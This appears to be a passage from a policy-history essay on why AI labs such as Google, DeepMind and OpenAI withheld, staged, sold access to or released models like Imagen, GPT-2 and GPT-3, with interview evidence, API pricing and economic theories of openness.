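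Google's Imagen followed in May 2022. It uses an existing language model, T5, to turn the description into numbers. An image model then starts from random noise and, guided by those numbers, removes it step by step until a picture of 64 by 64 pixels remains. Two more models enlarge that picture to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Google had already put T5's weights online for everyone, but Imagen as a whole was closed.

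Google backed its claims with a standard automatic score and human judgments. It wrote 200 test prompts, called DrawBench, and asked people to compare Imagen's pictures with those from other systems, including DALL·E 2. They preferred Imagen's for both quality and match to the prompt. Because Google published the prompts, outsiders could try them on any system they could use, but for Imagen they had only the pictures Google chose, mostly of animals and objects, and another menu of fixed words.

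The Imagen team explained its decision more fully than the teams behind most earlier systems. It cited possible misuse and wrote, "we have decided not to release code or a public demo." It had trained the model partly on LAION-400M, a public set of web images and captions that contained pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Early tests suggested that Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match occupations to Western gender stereotypes. The team said it would look for a way to allow outside auditing without unrestricted access.

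Outsiders could not measure the bias that Google described, which was probably the most important thing for them to check. They would have needed to generate many pictures of people from their own prompts, and Google had released few such pictures. Google's concerns were good reasons not to publish the weights, but they don't fully explain why it didn't offer researchers a supervised test, which would have carried much less risk.

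Google began a small public test of Imagen in November 2022 by adding it to AI Test Kitchen. Users could design a city or a cartoon monster by choosing from limited options, but could not type whatever they liked. In spring 2023, a research group backed by Stability AI released DeepFloyd IF, a model whose weights researchers could download. It followed Imagen's design closely and did slightly better on the same automatic score. As with AlphaZero, the rebuild supported the claim that the design worked, but researchers could not use it to measure how biased the original was.

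### Weighing the reasons

DeepMind probably didn't offer access to its game systems because they had no obvious use as products, although it did not give this reason. A few grandmasters might have paid well for AlphaZero, but that would have added little to Alphabet's revenue. DeepMind presented the program as a step toward general-purpose AI, and it could make that case with papers and matches alone.

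Running costs probably mattered more for the language models. Storing PaLM's 540 billion parameters at two bytes each takes about 1,080 gigabytes, or the memory of at least 14 of the 80-gigabyte processors that labs used at the time. In February 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Cost explains the lack of a free service better than the lack of a paid one, since OpenAI was already charging customers to use GPT-3. The announcements of Meena and LaMDA don't mention cost.

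Google most often gave misuse and bias as its reasons for withholding access, and its own tests support these concerns. A chatbot that invents facts in about three replies out of ten, as LaMDA did in the Everest test, could mislead many people. But Facebook and OpenAI faced similar problems in 2020, and Facebook let anyone download BlenderBot while OpenAI offered GPT-3 to approved customers under supervision. The risks were real, but each company also had to decide how much risk to accept and who should bear it.

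The evidence for commercial secrecy is mostly indirect. Tanksley and Wunsch think that DeepMind withheld AlphaZero's code to protect valuable intellectual property, and note that Google's market value rose by about 70% in the three years after AlphaGo's victory. They concede that the victory did not cause all of that rise, and the figure is weak evidence of why DeepMind kept the code. The Science paper is better evidence because it discloses three related patent applications. Shevlane observes that company labs sometimes patent methods they have published, though this is not widespread. A patent makes a method public while limiting who may use it, which suggests that DeepMind wanted control more than secrecy. DeepMind also published Chinchilla's training recipe, which a lab intent on secrecy would have been unlikely to do because the recipe was useful to every competitor.

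### Models the same labs gave away

Google announced the language model BERT in October 2018 and released its code and weights within weeks. BERT set records on a range of language tests, and many researchers began to build on it. A year later Google used it to improve its own search engine, so the company still profited from a model it had given away. Google had also released code for the Transformer, the network design behind BERT, GPT-3 and LaMDA.

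BERT had at most 340 million parameters and mainly analyzed text, so it was much less useful than a chatbot for producing spam or false news. Solaiman finds that language models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open, while more powerful ones tended to be closed. But size alone does not explain Google's choices. The largest version of T5, which Google released in 2019, had 11 billion parameters, about four times as many as Meena. The most obvious difference is that Meena was built to chat with the public about anything, while researchers used T5 mainly for set tasks such as translation and summarizing.

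OpenAI and DeepMind were also selective about what they released. OpenAI released weights for a version of CLIP the same month it announced DALL·E without access. In July 2021 DeepMind published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and was probably its most important scientific result. DeepMind at first barred commercial use of the weights, then dropped that restriction in early 2022, but it kept Gopher closed.

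## From staged release to a paid API: documents and interviews from OpenAI

OpenAI gave away its first GPT model in 2018, released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 and began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. Outsiders can follow these decisions more closely than similar ones at Google or DeepMind because OpenAI explained them publicly and Shevlane interviewed some of the people involved at the time.

He conducted 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021, most lasting about an hour. He met some interviewees at conferences and reached others through bulk emails to conference-paper authors. Most authors never replied, and he suspects that those who did were unusually interested in risk. He gave most interviewees pseudonyms. Much of the inside information comes from two OpenAI employees, a senior staff member he calls Cameron and a member of the policy team he calls Robin.

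Interviews like these are good evidence of the order of events, what worried the staff and how they worked, little of which companies put in their announcements. They are weaker evidence of why OpenAI made its decisions. Cameron and Robin could describe their own reasons, but other people also took part in the decisions, and both were talking to a researcher who studied AI risk. Shevlane writes that he lacked full access to OpenAI's internal workings, and he doesn't claim to know how its leaders weighed safety against profit. He also discloses that he joined DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors, in April 2022, after finishing his draft.

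### Four sizes of GPT-2 in nine months

When OpenAI began in 2015, its founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman said they wanted AI to be freely available to everyone. Altman argued that many AI systems, held by many people, would keep the occasional bad actor in check. By 2018 the company had changed its mind, writing in its charter that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future." OpenAI wrote this two years before it had a product, so the plan to publish less predates the API.

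GPT-2 was the first test of that plan. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. When given two sentences about scientists finding unicorns in the Andes, it continued them as a plausible news story that named an invented biologist and described the valley. Staff tried the model while it was in training, and some told Cameron, whom Shevlane interviewed, not to release it before the US elections of November 2018. A month or two later, Cameron used it in an airport to write false stories about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Colleagues who saw samples like these became more worried.

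OpenAI had other reasons besides fear of misuse for holding the model back. Cameron recalled people there asking, "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" They thought AI researchers would eventually need to be careful about what they published, and that it was better to start before the models became dangerous. They also wanted to speak first. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar model, and Cameron did not expect Google to experiment with a new release policy.

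On February 14, 2019, OpenAI published a paper, some of the code and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. That version had 117 million weights, and the largest had 1.5 billion. OpenAI had not fully settled on a plan at that point. It adopted the term "staged release" only in May, when it explained that it would release larger versions over time and assess the effects after each step. It released the largest in November.

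Many researchers disliked the policy. Some considered GPT-2 a small improvement on models that anyone could download, and saw OpenAI's warning as a way to claim credit for a breakthrough. Others complained that journalists had tried the model before scientists could. A more serious objection was that researchers could not study the risks of a model they did not have. OpenAI named only four outside groups it had let use the larger versions. The groups studied disinformation, use by extremists, bias and the detection of machine-written text. Robin defended bringing in specialists from outside the field, since AI researchers knew little about how someone might use fake text to bring down a government.

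Other groups soon built similar models. In late May 2019, Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. An adapted version could detect such articles, and Zellers took this as proof that researchers needed access to such models to build defenses. His team held back the largest version until September but sent it to researchers who asked by email. He vetted them mainly by searching for their names on Google.

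In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He had never worked with this kind of model. The project took about 200 hours and used computing he valued at $43,000, which Google gave him for free. OpenAI staff spoke to him the next day but did not persuade him to stop. He changed his mind after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, argued that labs needed to feel free to take their time. Leahy's model also turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.

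Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put their own full-size copy online in August. They too had free computing from Google, about $500,000 worth. Gokaslan said they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. He thought Google wanted researchers to publish work that showed off its chips. A team at the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September.

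Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's policy kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Hugging Face were among the companies that cooperated, and all three held back similar models. But a single group could end the delay for everyone, and Cameron admitted that the copies had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the largest version. OpenAI also reported in November that the machine-written disinformation it had feared on public platforms had not yet appeared.

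### A paper meant to be dull

GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 and took over 100 times as much computing to train. In *Language models are few-shot learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model this large could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. For instance, they asked it to translate English into French, gave "sea otter" and its French name as an example, and then gave "cheese", for which the correct answer was "fromage". GPT-3 did well on many of these tests, from translation to three-digit arithmetic. People also had difficulty telling its news articles from those by human writers, which made the problem that had worried OpenAI in 2019 more serious.

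Cameron told Shevlane that GPT-3 had existed for a long time before the paper came out. OpenAI had delayed the paper, partly because some staff worried about speeding up progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Cameron thought the delay, which lasted months, was too short to matter much. It was also stressful, since another lab could have published first.

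Cameron said that when OpenAI did publish, the responsible course was to "release just a really big, dull paper." The authors filled the GPT-3 paper with graphs and analysis and gave little prominence to samples of the model's writing. OpenAI had introduced GPT-2 with a long blog post, but the GPT-3 authors announced their paper on Twitter, and OpenAI's own page for it, dated May 28, 2020, contains little more than the abstract. This fits Cameron's account, though many research papers are unintentionally long and dull.

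By then OpenAI was preparing a product. According to Cameron, researchers had built an internal API in about January 2020 so that more colleagues could try the company's larger models, because they had noticed that they learned more about a model when more people used it. Staff soon began to think the tool might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Cameron thought earning revenue would help the relationship. Cameron said OpenAI also had "a slight incentive to try and make some money."

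This account is plausible because Cameron had no obvious reason to invent the research origin and openly described the commercial motive. But it is one person's memory, and the word "slight" may understate how much OpenAI needed money. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it saw commercial products as one way to get enough funding to succeed.

The private test version opened on June 11, 2020. Early customers included the study app Quizlet, the discussion site Reddit, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. The general public paid little attention until the middle of July, when early users began posting what they had made. The most popular posts that Shevlane found showed GPT-3 writing working code. He collected about 63,000 tweets from July 12 to 22 that mentioned the model. The rate rose from almost none to about 900 tweets every three hours, and Google searches peaked at about the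 same time. On July 18, in *Tempering Expectations for GPT-3 and OpenAI’s API*, the programmer Simon Willison praised the demonstrations but also recommended a commentary by Max Woolf that urged more modest expectations.

The surge began nearly two months after the paper became public, so people were probably reacting mostly to the demonstrations. Shevlane warns that Twitter may not have given him every relevant tweet, so the timing of the surge is more reliable than the tweet totals. Users tend to share their best results, which made the demonstrations as selective as a lab's own samples.

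OpenAI's researchers had tried to avoid hype, but a commercial product needed publicity. Several of the company's safety researchers left in late 2020 to start their own organization, and many onlookers assumed they objected to its move into commercial products. Those who left had not publicly criticized OpenAI when Shevlane wrote, so any link between the API and their departure is a guess.

### Using the API, from application to launch

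In 2020, prospective customers had to fill in a form and wait for approval. Once approved, they could start in the Playground, a web page with a box for text. They chose one of several model sizes, set the temperature and the length of the reply, and clicked a button. The page could color each word of the reply by how likely the model had calculated it to be, which helped customers see where the model was uncertain.

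To adapt earlier language models to a new task, developers usually collected labelled examples and trained the model on them, which required their own copy of the weights. With GPT-3, they often had to change only the prompt. Shevlane argues that this made an API more practical, because customers had less need to change the model itself. Customers who still wanted extra training could later upload their examples to OpenAI's servers and use the adjusted model from there.

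Once a prompt worked, the developer could build it into a product through the API, but OpenAI reviewed the product before the public could use it. OpenAI's launch post listed the review questions, such as who the users would be, how the developer would deal with misuse and how open-ended the product was. A product that generated large amounts of text from any prompt was harder to approve because people could use it for almost anything. Developers could make such a product safer by limiting the length of replies, restricting the topics or having a person check the text. Robin said that staff sometimes asked the developer for a test account and tried to misuse the product.

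OpenAI wrote that it would end access for uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking public support for a cause). It updated the launch post in September 2020, so it may have added some of the details after the first customers joined. By early 2022 its rules were much longer and banned, for example, products for posting on social media, targeting ads or giving psychiatric help, and even products that sorted tweets by political opinion.

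GPT-2 could probably have done some of these things too, but OpenAI had said much less about them in 2019. One explanation is that OpenAI had learned more by 2022 and GPT-3 was more capable. Shevlane adds that people tend to discuss the risks they can do something about. With GPT-2, OpenAI could only decide whether to release each version. Through the API, it could allow one use of a model and forbid another, so it had a reason to think about each use in detail.

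After a product launched, OpenAI's software could check it automatically, for example by confirming that it put an approved prompt at the start of every request. Staff also built classifiers, including one that looked for political text, partly to find out whether anyone was using GPT-3 to write election propaganda. Cameron hoped that automatic tools would eventually do 95% of this work. Shevlane did not learn how these tools worked, and his interviews give no error rates, so they don't show how much OpenAI missed.

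OpenAI could shut off customers who broke the rules. It could also forbid a use it had previously approved, although this would hurt customers who had built a business around that use. Shevlane expected OpenAI to ask for changes first in such cases, as it did with the game AI Dungeon.

### What the first customers paid

In early September 2020, OpenAI told its test users, who had so far paid nothing, that prices would take effect on October 1. The independent writer Gwern Branwen posted the details on Reddit. OpenAI confirmed this to Tech Monitor (2020) and said the API was still in a limited private test, with no date for general availability. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain’t cheap* lists the plans in full.

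| Plan | Monthly price | Tokens included | Average price per 1,000 included tokens | Each extra 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Free, for up to three months | 100,000 in total | None | Not offered |
| Create | $100 | 2 million | 5 cents | 8 cents |
| Build | $400 | 10 million | 4 cents | 6 cents |
| Scale | By agreement with OpenAI | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |

Two million tokens were enough for about 3,000 pages of text. Even so, Synced (2020) reported worries that the price would put GPT-3 out of reach of startups, and The Next Web expected it to exclude most hobbyists. Murat Ayfer ran PhilosopherAI, a free website that used GPT-3 to write short texts on any subject a visitor entered. It had answered 850,000 queries and produced about 613 million characters. Ayfer told Tech Monitor that this much text would have cost about $6,000 under the new plans, or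 close to $18,000 with the longer prompts the site sent behind the scenes. He thought developers would have to pass the cost on to users, so only products that people really wanted would survive.

These were monthly plans, although customers paid by the token once they had used up their allowance. By early 2022 OpenAI had replaced them with pay-as-you-go pricing, though the exact date is unclear. The earliest pay-as-you-go price OpenAI documents for Davinci, the largest model, is 6 cents per 1,000 tokens. OpenAI (2022) listed this as the old price when it announced a cut to 2 cents from September 1, 2022. It had also charged 6 cents for extra tokens under the Build plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* noted that the cut came after almost two years, which suggests that the 6-cent price dated from around the end of the free period.

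Shevlane gives two prices that do not agree. He writes in his main text that $1 bought very roughly 10,000 words from the largest model, but a footnote gives the price as 2 cents per 1,000 tokens in February 2022. According to OpenAI's *Language models*, 1,000 tokens are about 750 words. The number of words that $1 buys is then:

words per dollar = 750 ÷ price per 1,000 tokens in dollars

At 6 cents this comes to 12,500 words, close to Shevlane's rough figure. At 2 cents it would be 37,500. The main text is therefore about right for February 2022, and the footnote probably combines the later price with the earlier date. Shevlane's dissertation cites a survey published on August 26, 2022, so he was still revising it around the time of the price cut.

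OpenAI charged the same rate for the prompt and the reply. Summarizing a 1,000-word article in 100 words would have used about 1,470 tokens and cost almost 9 cents with Davinci at the old price. Customers with simpler tasks could choose a smaller model. The cheapest, Ada, cost 0.08 cents per 1,000 tokens before the price cut, one seventy-fifth of Davinci's price.

### Why OpenAI sold access and kept the weights

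OpenAI gave three reasons in its launch post for offering an API instead of publishing the models. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that few organizations could run them, and an API would let smaller organizations use them. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by changing or ending access, which it could not do with a model people had already downloaded.

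Shevlane's interviews support OpenAI's claim that it needed money, but OpenAI left out a related reason. If it had published GPT-3's weights, any large cloud company could have sold the same model, perhaps for less. Robin was thinking about this kind of competition and said that if similar models became freely available, OpenAI could stay ahead by answering requests faster, running a more reliable service, and keeping its models up to date. OpenAI was probably protecting a product as well as raising money for research.

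The cost of running GPT-3 was a real obstacle. Cameron pointed out that academics would need a cluster of computers and rare skills to use a model of that size. Leahy, who by then wanted an open version of GPT-3, agreed that the hardware would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. His group had released a model with 2.7 billion weights, and people constantly complained that even this was too big for them to use.

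But this explains only why an API was useful. OpenAI could have offered an API and also published the weights. Small businesses would have lost nothing, and the few universities and companies with enough computers could have studied or modified the model. The decision to withhold the weights therefore depended on the other two reasons.

The interviews are consistent with the documents on misuse. Robin described the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2." Researchers had been annoyed at having to wait for the larger versions of GPT-2. With an API, OpenAI could give them access to the largest model immediately and still be able to withdraw it. GPT-3 was also too expensive for a student to copy with free computing from Google, so OpenAI's rules would matter for longer.

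OpenAI also gave up some business to keep control. It kept a waiting list for 17 months, reviewed products one by one and turned away whole categories of customers, such as political campaigns. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have moved faster. But the restrictions also helped OpenAI commercially, by reducing the risk of a scandal that could have damaged a young product and by keeping demand within what its servers could handle.

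Robin said OpenAI also wanted to influence other companies. OpenAI put its rules online partly to shape how people thought about governing language models. This seems to have had some effect. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sold access to a similar model, wrote usage rules much like OpenAI's. Shevlane noticed that many mentions of AI21's name in its terms linked to OpenAI's charter.

The evidence doesn't show which reason mattered most. Shevlane acknowledges that the API may have begun mainly as a business plan, with protection against misuse as a bonus. A company needs control over access both to charge for a model and to prevent abuse, so the same API would have served either purpose. But the interviews make it unlikely that OpenAI invented the safety rationale afterwards as an excuse, because Cameron and others had worried about misuse since GPT-2 and had delayed the GPT-3 paper before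 there was a product to promote.

### AI Dungeon and Liam Porr's blog

Two incidents show how well OpenAI's controls worked in practice. Shevlane describes both, and he interviewed one of the people involved.

AI Dungeon was an online adventure game in which players typed what they wanted to do and GPT-3 continued the story. In April 2021 it emerged that some players were using the game to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI had detected this through its monitoring, and it asked the game's developers to add a filter.

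Players complained that the filter blocked innocent text, such as "8-year-old laptop", and that it threatened their privacy. The privacy complaint was understandable, because both people and programs have to examine what players write to find forbidden stories. Robin said OpenAI had been ahead of others in watching for political content but had not expected this kind of abuse. The case supports OpenAI's claim that it could correct a problem after launch, but it also shows that review before launch did not prevent every serious misuse.

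OpenAI failed to notice a different kind of misuse in the summer of 2020. Liam Porr, an undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to test whether GPT-3 could write blog posts that readers would take for human work. He had no access to the API, so he asked a PhD student who had it to run his prompts. For each post, Porr wrote a title, a short summary and the first few sentences. He then picked the best of five to ten versions from GPT-3 and edited it very little.

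Porr published about one post a day for two weeks and shared them on sites including Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One post, which advised people who felt unproductive to stop overthinking, became the top item on the forum. He ended the experiment himself. OpenAI had approved the PhD student but did not know that someone else was choosing the prompts.

A better classifier might not have helped. The posts contained ordinary self-help advice, and a customer could have generated the same text for a legitimate purpose. They were deceptive because Porr published them without saying a machine had written them, which OpenAI could not see from the requests. As Porr told Shevlane, the text alone often doesn't reveal whether someone is using it well or badly. A PhD student interviewed for the dissertation said it would be easy to pose as a researcher studying fake news while secretly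 producing it.

The experiment took place in the first months of the test period, and two weeks of harmless posts would have been hard to spot at any time, so it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would have noticed a large spam campaign a year later. It led OpenAI to explain its rules more fully to developers. Cameron said the rules were hard to write down because OpenAI was happy for a researcher to show GPT-3 to friends or quote it in a paper, but not to put it on a stage and ask it inflammatory questions about religion.

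### The end of the waiting list

On November 18, 2021, OpenAI opened the API to developers in all supported countries. OpenAI (2021) credited its progress on safeguards, including newer models that followed instructions better and a free filter for developers' products. Tens of thousands of developers were already using the service. The announcement gives no figures for how well the safeguards worked, so outsiders could not tell how much safer the API had become or whether OpenAI had also become more willing to accept risk.

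At the same time, OpenAI published a clearer list of banned content, which covered hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, political campaigning, spam, deception, malware and most sexual material. The company said it had banned adult content because its system could not reliably separate harmful uses from acceptable ones, and that it hoped to allow some adult content as its filters improved. AI Dungeon's players had run into the same problem seven months earlier.

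New customers could now sign up and start experimenting the same day. They still needed OpenAI's approval before they could launch a product.

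## Theories of why a lab withholds, sells or gives away a model

Researchers in AI governance and economics have proposed general explanations of why a lab withholds a model, sells access to it or gives it away. Some are arguments about how a lab should prevent harm, so they explain its behavior only if its leaders accepted them. The economic theories start from a lab's need to earn money and predict different behavior for companies with different businesses.

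### Structured access

In *Structured access* (2022), Shevlane makes the safety case for offering models through an interface. He proposes that developers allow "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their AI systems instead of distributing them openly. The aim is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading while letting people use the safe ones. The developer has to limit what users do with the model and stop them from altering or reverse-engineering it to get around those limits.

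An interface also leaves the lab more choices, since the lab can still publish the weights later but could not undo publication. This makes the interface a safer first step when nobody knows how people will misuse a new model, even if the weights turn out to be harmless.

The argument works only if the developer can tell harmful uses from harmless ones, which OpenAI could not do with Liam Porr's blog. It also fails if another lab offers a similar model without rules, because anyone OpenAI turned away could use that model instead.

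A lab acting on this argument would widen access as its safeguards improved and would refuse some paying customers. It would withhold a model completely only if it thought even supervised use was too dangerous. OpenAI's long waiting list fits this pattern better than Google's decision not to let researchers test Imagen.

### The compute moat

OpenAI lost control of GPT-2 within months because students and companies could afford to build similar models. Shevlane argues that GPT-3 was easier to control because of a "compute moat". When only a few groups can afford to train a model, those groups decide who uses it and for what. Their control should last longer if the model costs more to train.

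Cost matters most when the methods are already public. Robin, the OpenAI policy employee, described models as "basically like compressed compute" and said that GPT-3's design and training were very similar to GPT-2's. DeepMind's AlphaFold, by contrast, depended more on clever methods than on computing power.

Connor Leahy's second attempt to copy an OpenAI model shows how the difficulty of building large models protected OpenAI from competitors. He had been able to rebuild GPT-2 alone, partly because it fitted on a single graphics processor. A model the size of GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which took a team of engineers. His group, EleutherAI, was ready to give up by December 2020 because Google could not lend it enough computing power. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency mining company moving into cloud computing, then offered its processors in return for help testing them.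 A worldwide chip shortage delayed the project again. In February 2022 the group released a model with 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, had called the moat "tiny" and expected it to last "a year, at best." It lasted nearly two years, from the API's launch in June 2020 until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. Other large companies could afford to build similar models before then. By February 2022, Shevlane had listed models from DeepMind, Huawei, a South Korean company, and Microsoft working with NVIDIA, all of them kept private. Any of these companies could have ended OpenAI's control sooner by releasing its model, so the moat depended on their restraint as well as on the price of computing.

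Robin expected labs to keep control of their models for longer once training runs cost billions of dollars, since no cloud company would donate that much computing as a favor. Training runs did become much larger, but high costs don't protect a lab when other wealthy companies give their models away. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only about four months. That gap measures ability rather than the time needed to copy a particular model, but it is hard to reconcile with Robin's prediction.

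### Pliability

A lab that keeps its weights private needs customers who are willing to use the model remotely. Shevlane argues that GPT-3 suited such customers because it was pliable, meaning that people could adapt it to a task with little data or engineering. He distinguishes pliability from generality, a model's underlying capacity to do many different tasks. A very general model could still need a lot of retraining before it did any one of them well.

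Before GPT-3, a company that wanted to sort customer complaints might have used BERT to turn each complaint into a list of numbers, then trained other software on those numbers. Engineers often needed their own copy of the model to adjust it. Once a prompt was enough to adapt a model to a task, many different products could use one central service.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) has a simple way to describe the customer's choice. The customer earns θ from each unit of use and pays the developer a fee, w:

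revenue kept per unit of use = θ − w

The customer also has to pay to adapt the model, which costs less when the developer makes the model more open. A pliable model is cheap to adapt even when its weights are private, so the customer has less to gain from switching to a model it can download. The developer can then charge a higher fee without losing the customer.

If this is right, API sales should be more common for models that customers can adapt with prompts than for models they must retrain on their own data. The difference may be small, because OpenAI eventually offered retraining through the API too.

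The argument also favors a central service, but the model's developer does not have to run it. A cloud company can host an open-weight model and let customers adapt it by prompt in the same way. The ability to adapt a model by prompt therefore helps explain why customers accepted an API, but not why OpenAI kept the weights private.

### Credit, sales and related products

Research is expensive to do and often cheap to copy, so a company needs a way to recover its costs. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj use two ideas from innovation economics to explain who profits from an invention. Appropriability is how well a firm can control the knowledge it produces. Complementary assets are what else a firm needs to turn that knowledge into a successful product, which for generative AI includes computers, private training data and information from users. The economists expect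 rivals to overcome patents and secrecy, but they think a few large firms will still dominate the market because they control these assets.

Publishing can benefit a company even when it has nothing to sell. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers build their reputations. The most talented young researchers have the most to gain, so a lab that wants to hire them has a self-interested reason to publish. Original research also helps a company's staff understand and use other people's discoveries.

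The desire to gain credit without helping competitors probably explains announcements without access better than any of the other theories. A paper with impressive scores brings credit and job applications even if nobody outside the lab can use the system. Releasing the weights might bring more credit, but would also give competitors a finished product.

*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats the choice between reputation and revenue as a game. A developer that opens its model gains only reputation, and gains more of it the better the model performs. A developer that keeps its model closed bargains with a specialist company over the revenue from a product they build on it. Leaving costs aside, the developer does better by opening the model when the added reputation is worth more than its share of the revenue.

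Selling should become more attractive as a model's lead over free alternatives grows. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, tested this with data on major language models and their scores on a common benchmark. When a model scored 10 points higher on a 100-point scale than the best open model, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. This is an association, and the labs with the best models may have differed from the others in ways the benchmark doesn't capture.

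Giving a model away can also be profitable if it increases demand for something else. Bostrom compares this to a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. The company can profit from its own deposits even if every other mine copies the method. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) gives the example of TensorFlow, a free toolkit for building AI systems that Google released and designed to work well with the TPU chips it rents out through its cloud service. Foster also describes releases of old or small models as free samples that lead customers to a company's paid service.

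Habibi expects the most open companies to be those that own a moderate share of the products that could use their models. A startup with few other products needs the revenue from its API. A company that owned nearly every such product would gain little from outside help, because its own staff could already do most of the work. Companies in between gain most when outsiders improve the model. Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies are in this middle group, because language models have so many uses. In the data, the largest technology companies were about 20% more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers. But Habibi designed the theory with these results in mind, so they are not an independent test of it.

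In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to measure these benefits using data from Hugging Face. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs to the developer. They attribute the rest to what developers learn from people who adapt the model, which helps the developers build a better one next time. The estimate is preliminary and depends heavily on their assumptions. They set the costs so that their economic model would match the choices companies had made, then worked out how much future benefit would justify those choices. If a company opened a model for prestige or to hurt a competitor, their method could count this as a benefit from learning.

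Open models seem to earn little direct income. Mozilla, which supports open software, reports in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn about 4% of the revenue. For the same amount of work, they therefore earn about one twelfth as much as closed models. A company that gives away an expensive model must therefore expect to benefit in some other way, or care about something besides profit.

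### Bostrom on the effects of openness

Bostrom mainly asked whether openness in AI would be good for the world, not whether it would be profitable. He usually used "openness" to mean publishing code and scientific ideas promptly. In the short run, he expected this to spread existing techniques, since copying software costs almost nothing. He thought the effect would be small, because so much was already public, but probably good.

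Over a longer period, if a law or custom made every lab publish, some might invest less in research because they could no longer profit from keeping discoveries to themselves. But researchers would also waste less time repeating each other's work. Bostrom could not tell which effect would be larger. He thought progress was more likely to speed up if a single lab chose to be more open, since this would leave most other labs' incentives unchanged.

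His main long-run worry was a close race to build AI that is more capable than people. The leading lab might have a working system but need six more months to build and test its safety controls. If its nearest rival is a year behind, it can take that time and stay ahead. If many labs have the same code and are only weeks behind, one of them may go ahead without the controls. In a close race, a lab may also fall behind if it uses a control that slows its system down.

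Bostrom also saw long-run benefits in openness. It would make it harder for a small group to keep the rewards of advanced AI for itself, and outsiders could help with safety. He thought they might contribute more to safety than to performance, because a lab can measure how well its system performs but can more easily fool itself about how safe it is.

He therefore favored sharing safety methods and letting outsiders work on safety without giving them too much sensitive information. An API for researchers comes close to this, although he wrote three years before OpenAI launched one. He also observed that if everyone had the same algorithms, labs would differ mainly in computing power and data. A lab with many computers therefore gives up less by publishing a method than by publishing a trained model. DeepMind, for example, explained how it trained Chinchilla but kept the weights.

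A lab could also be open at first, while the risks were low, and become more closed later. Bostrom warned that early openness therefore would not guarantee that the lab would share advanced AI. OpenAI took roughly this path between its founding in 2015 and its 2018 charter.

### How a rival's release can change the decision

A company has to weigh several of these considerations at once. Suppose it has built a chatbot and is deciding whether to sell access for a year or withhold it. The advantage of selling over withholding is:

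advantage of selling = S − C − pL − R + W

S is expected sales and C is the cost of running the service. The chance of a scandal is p, and L is what a scandal would cost the company. R is the cost of helping rivals, who can study the product or train on its outputs. W is the existing business the company would lose without a chatbot. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Invented figures, in $ million | Before a rival's release | After a rival's release |
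|---|---|---|
| Expected sales (S) | 100 | 80 |
| Cost of serving (C) | 40 | 32 |
| Expected harm to reputation (pL) | 50 | 20 |
| Help to rivals (R) | 30 | 10 |
| Business lost by withholding (W) | 0 | 25 |
| Advantage of selling | −20 | +43 |

At first, a scandal would cost the company $1 billion and has a 5% chance of happening, so the company does better by withholding the chatbot. Then a rival releases a similar one. Sharing the market would reduce the company's expected sales, and the cost of serving them, by a fifth. But the public has become used to chatbots making mistakes, and the chance of a scandal falls to 2%. The rival also has less to learn from the company's product, and some customers will leave if the company doesn't offer something similar. Selling becomes the better choice, even though the chatbot would earn less than before and is no safer.

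If the chance of a scandal had stayed at 5%, selling would still have been better by $13 million. But if the company had also expected to keep all its existing customers, withholding would have been better by $12 million.

The same calculation may explain why a startup might release first. If a scandal would cost the startup only $200 million, the expected harm from releasing before anyone else is $10 million, and selling is better than withholding by $20 million. Jeff Dean made a similar point when he told Google's staff that Google faced more reputational risk than a startup.

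The example leaves out harm to the public and any value in keeping the model for the company's own AI research. A company that cared about public harm would also subtract that. A rival's release would reduce the amount subtracted only if people who wanted to misuse the company's chatbot could do the same damage with the rival's.

### Concentrated power and outside study

The main objection to structured access is that it gives a few companies too much power. They decide which uses are acceptable and what outsiders can learn about their models, and they can present a commercial decision as a safety measure. People worried about this before the GPT-3 API existed. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) said that many were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values.

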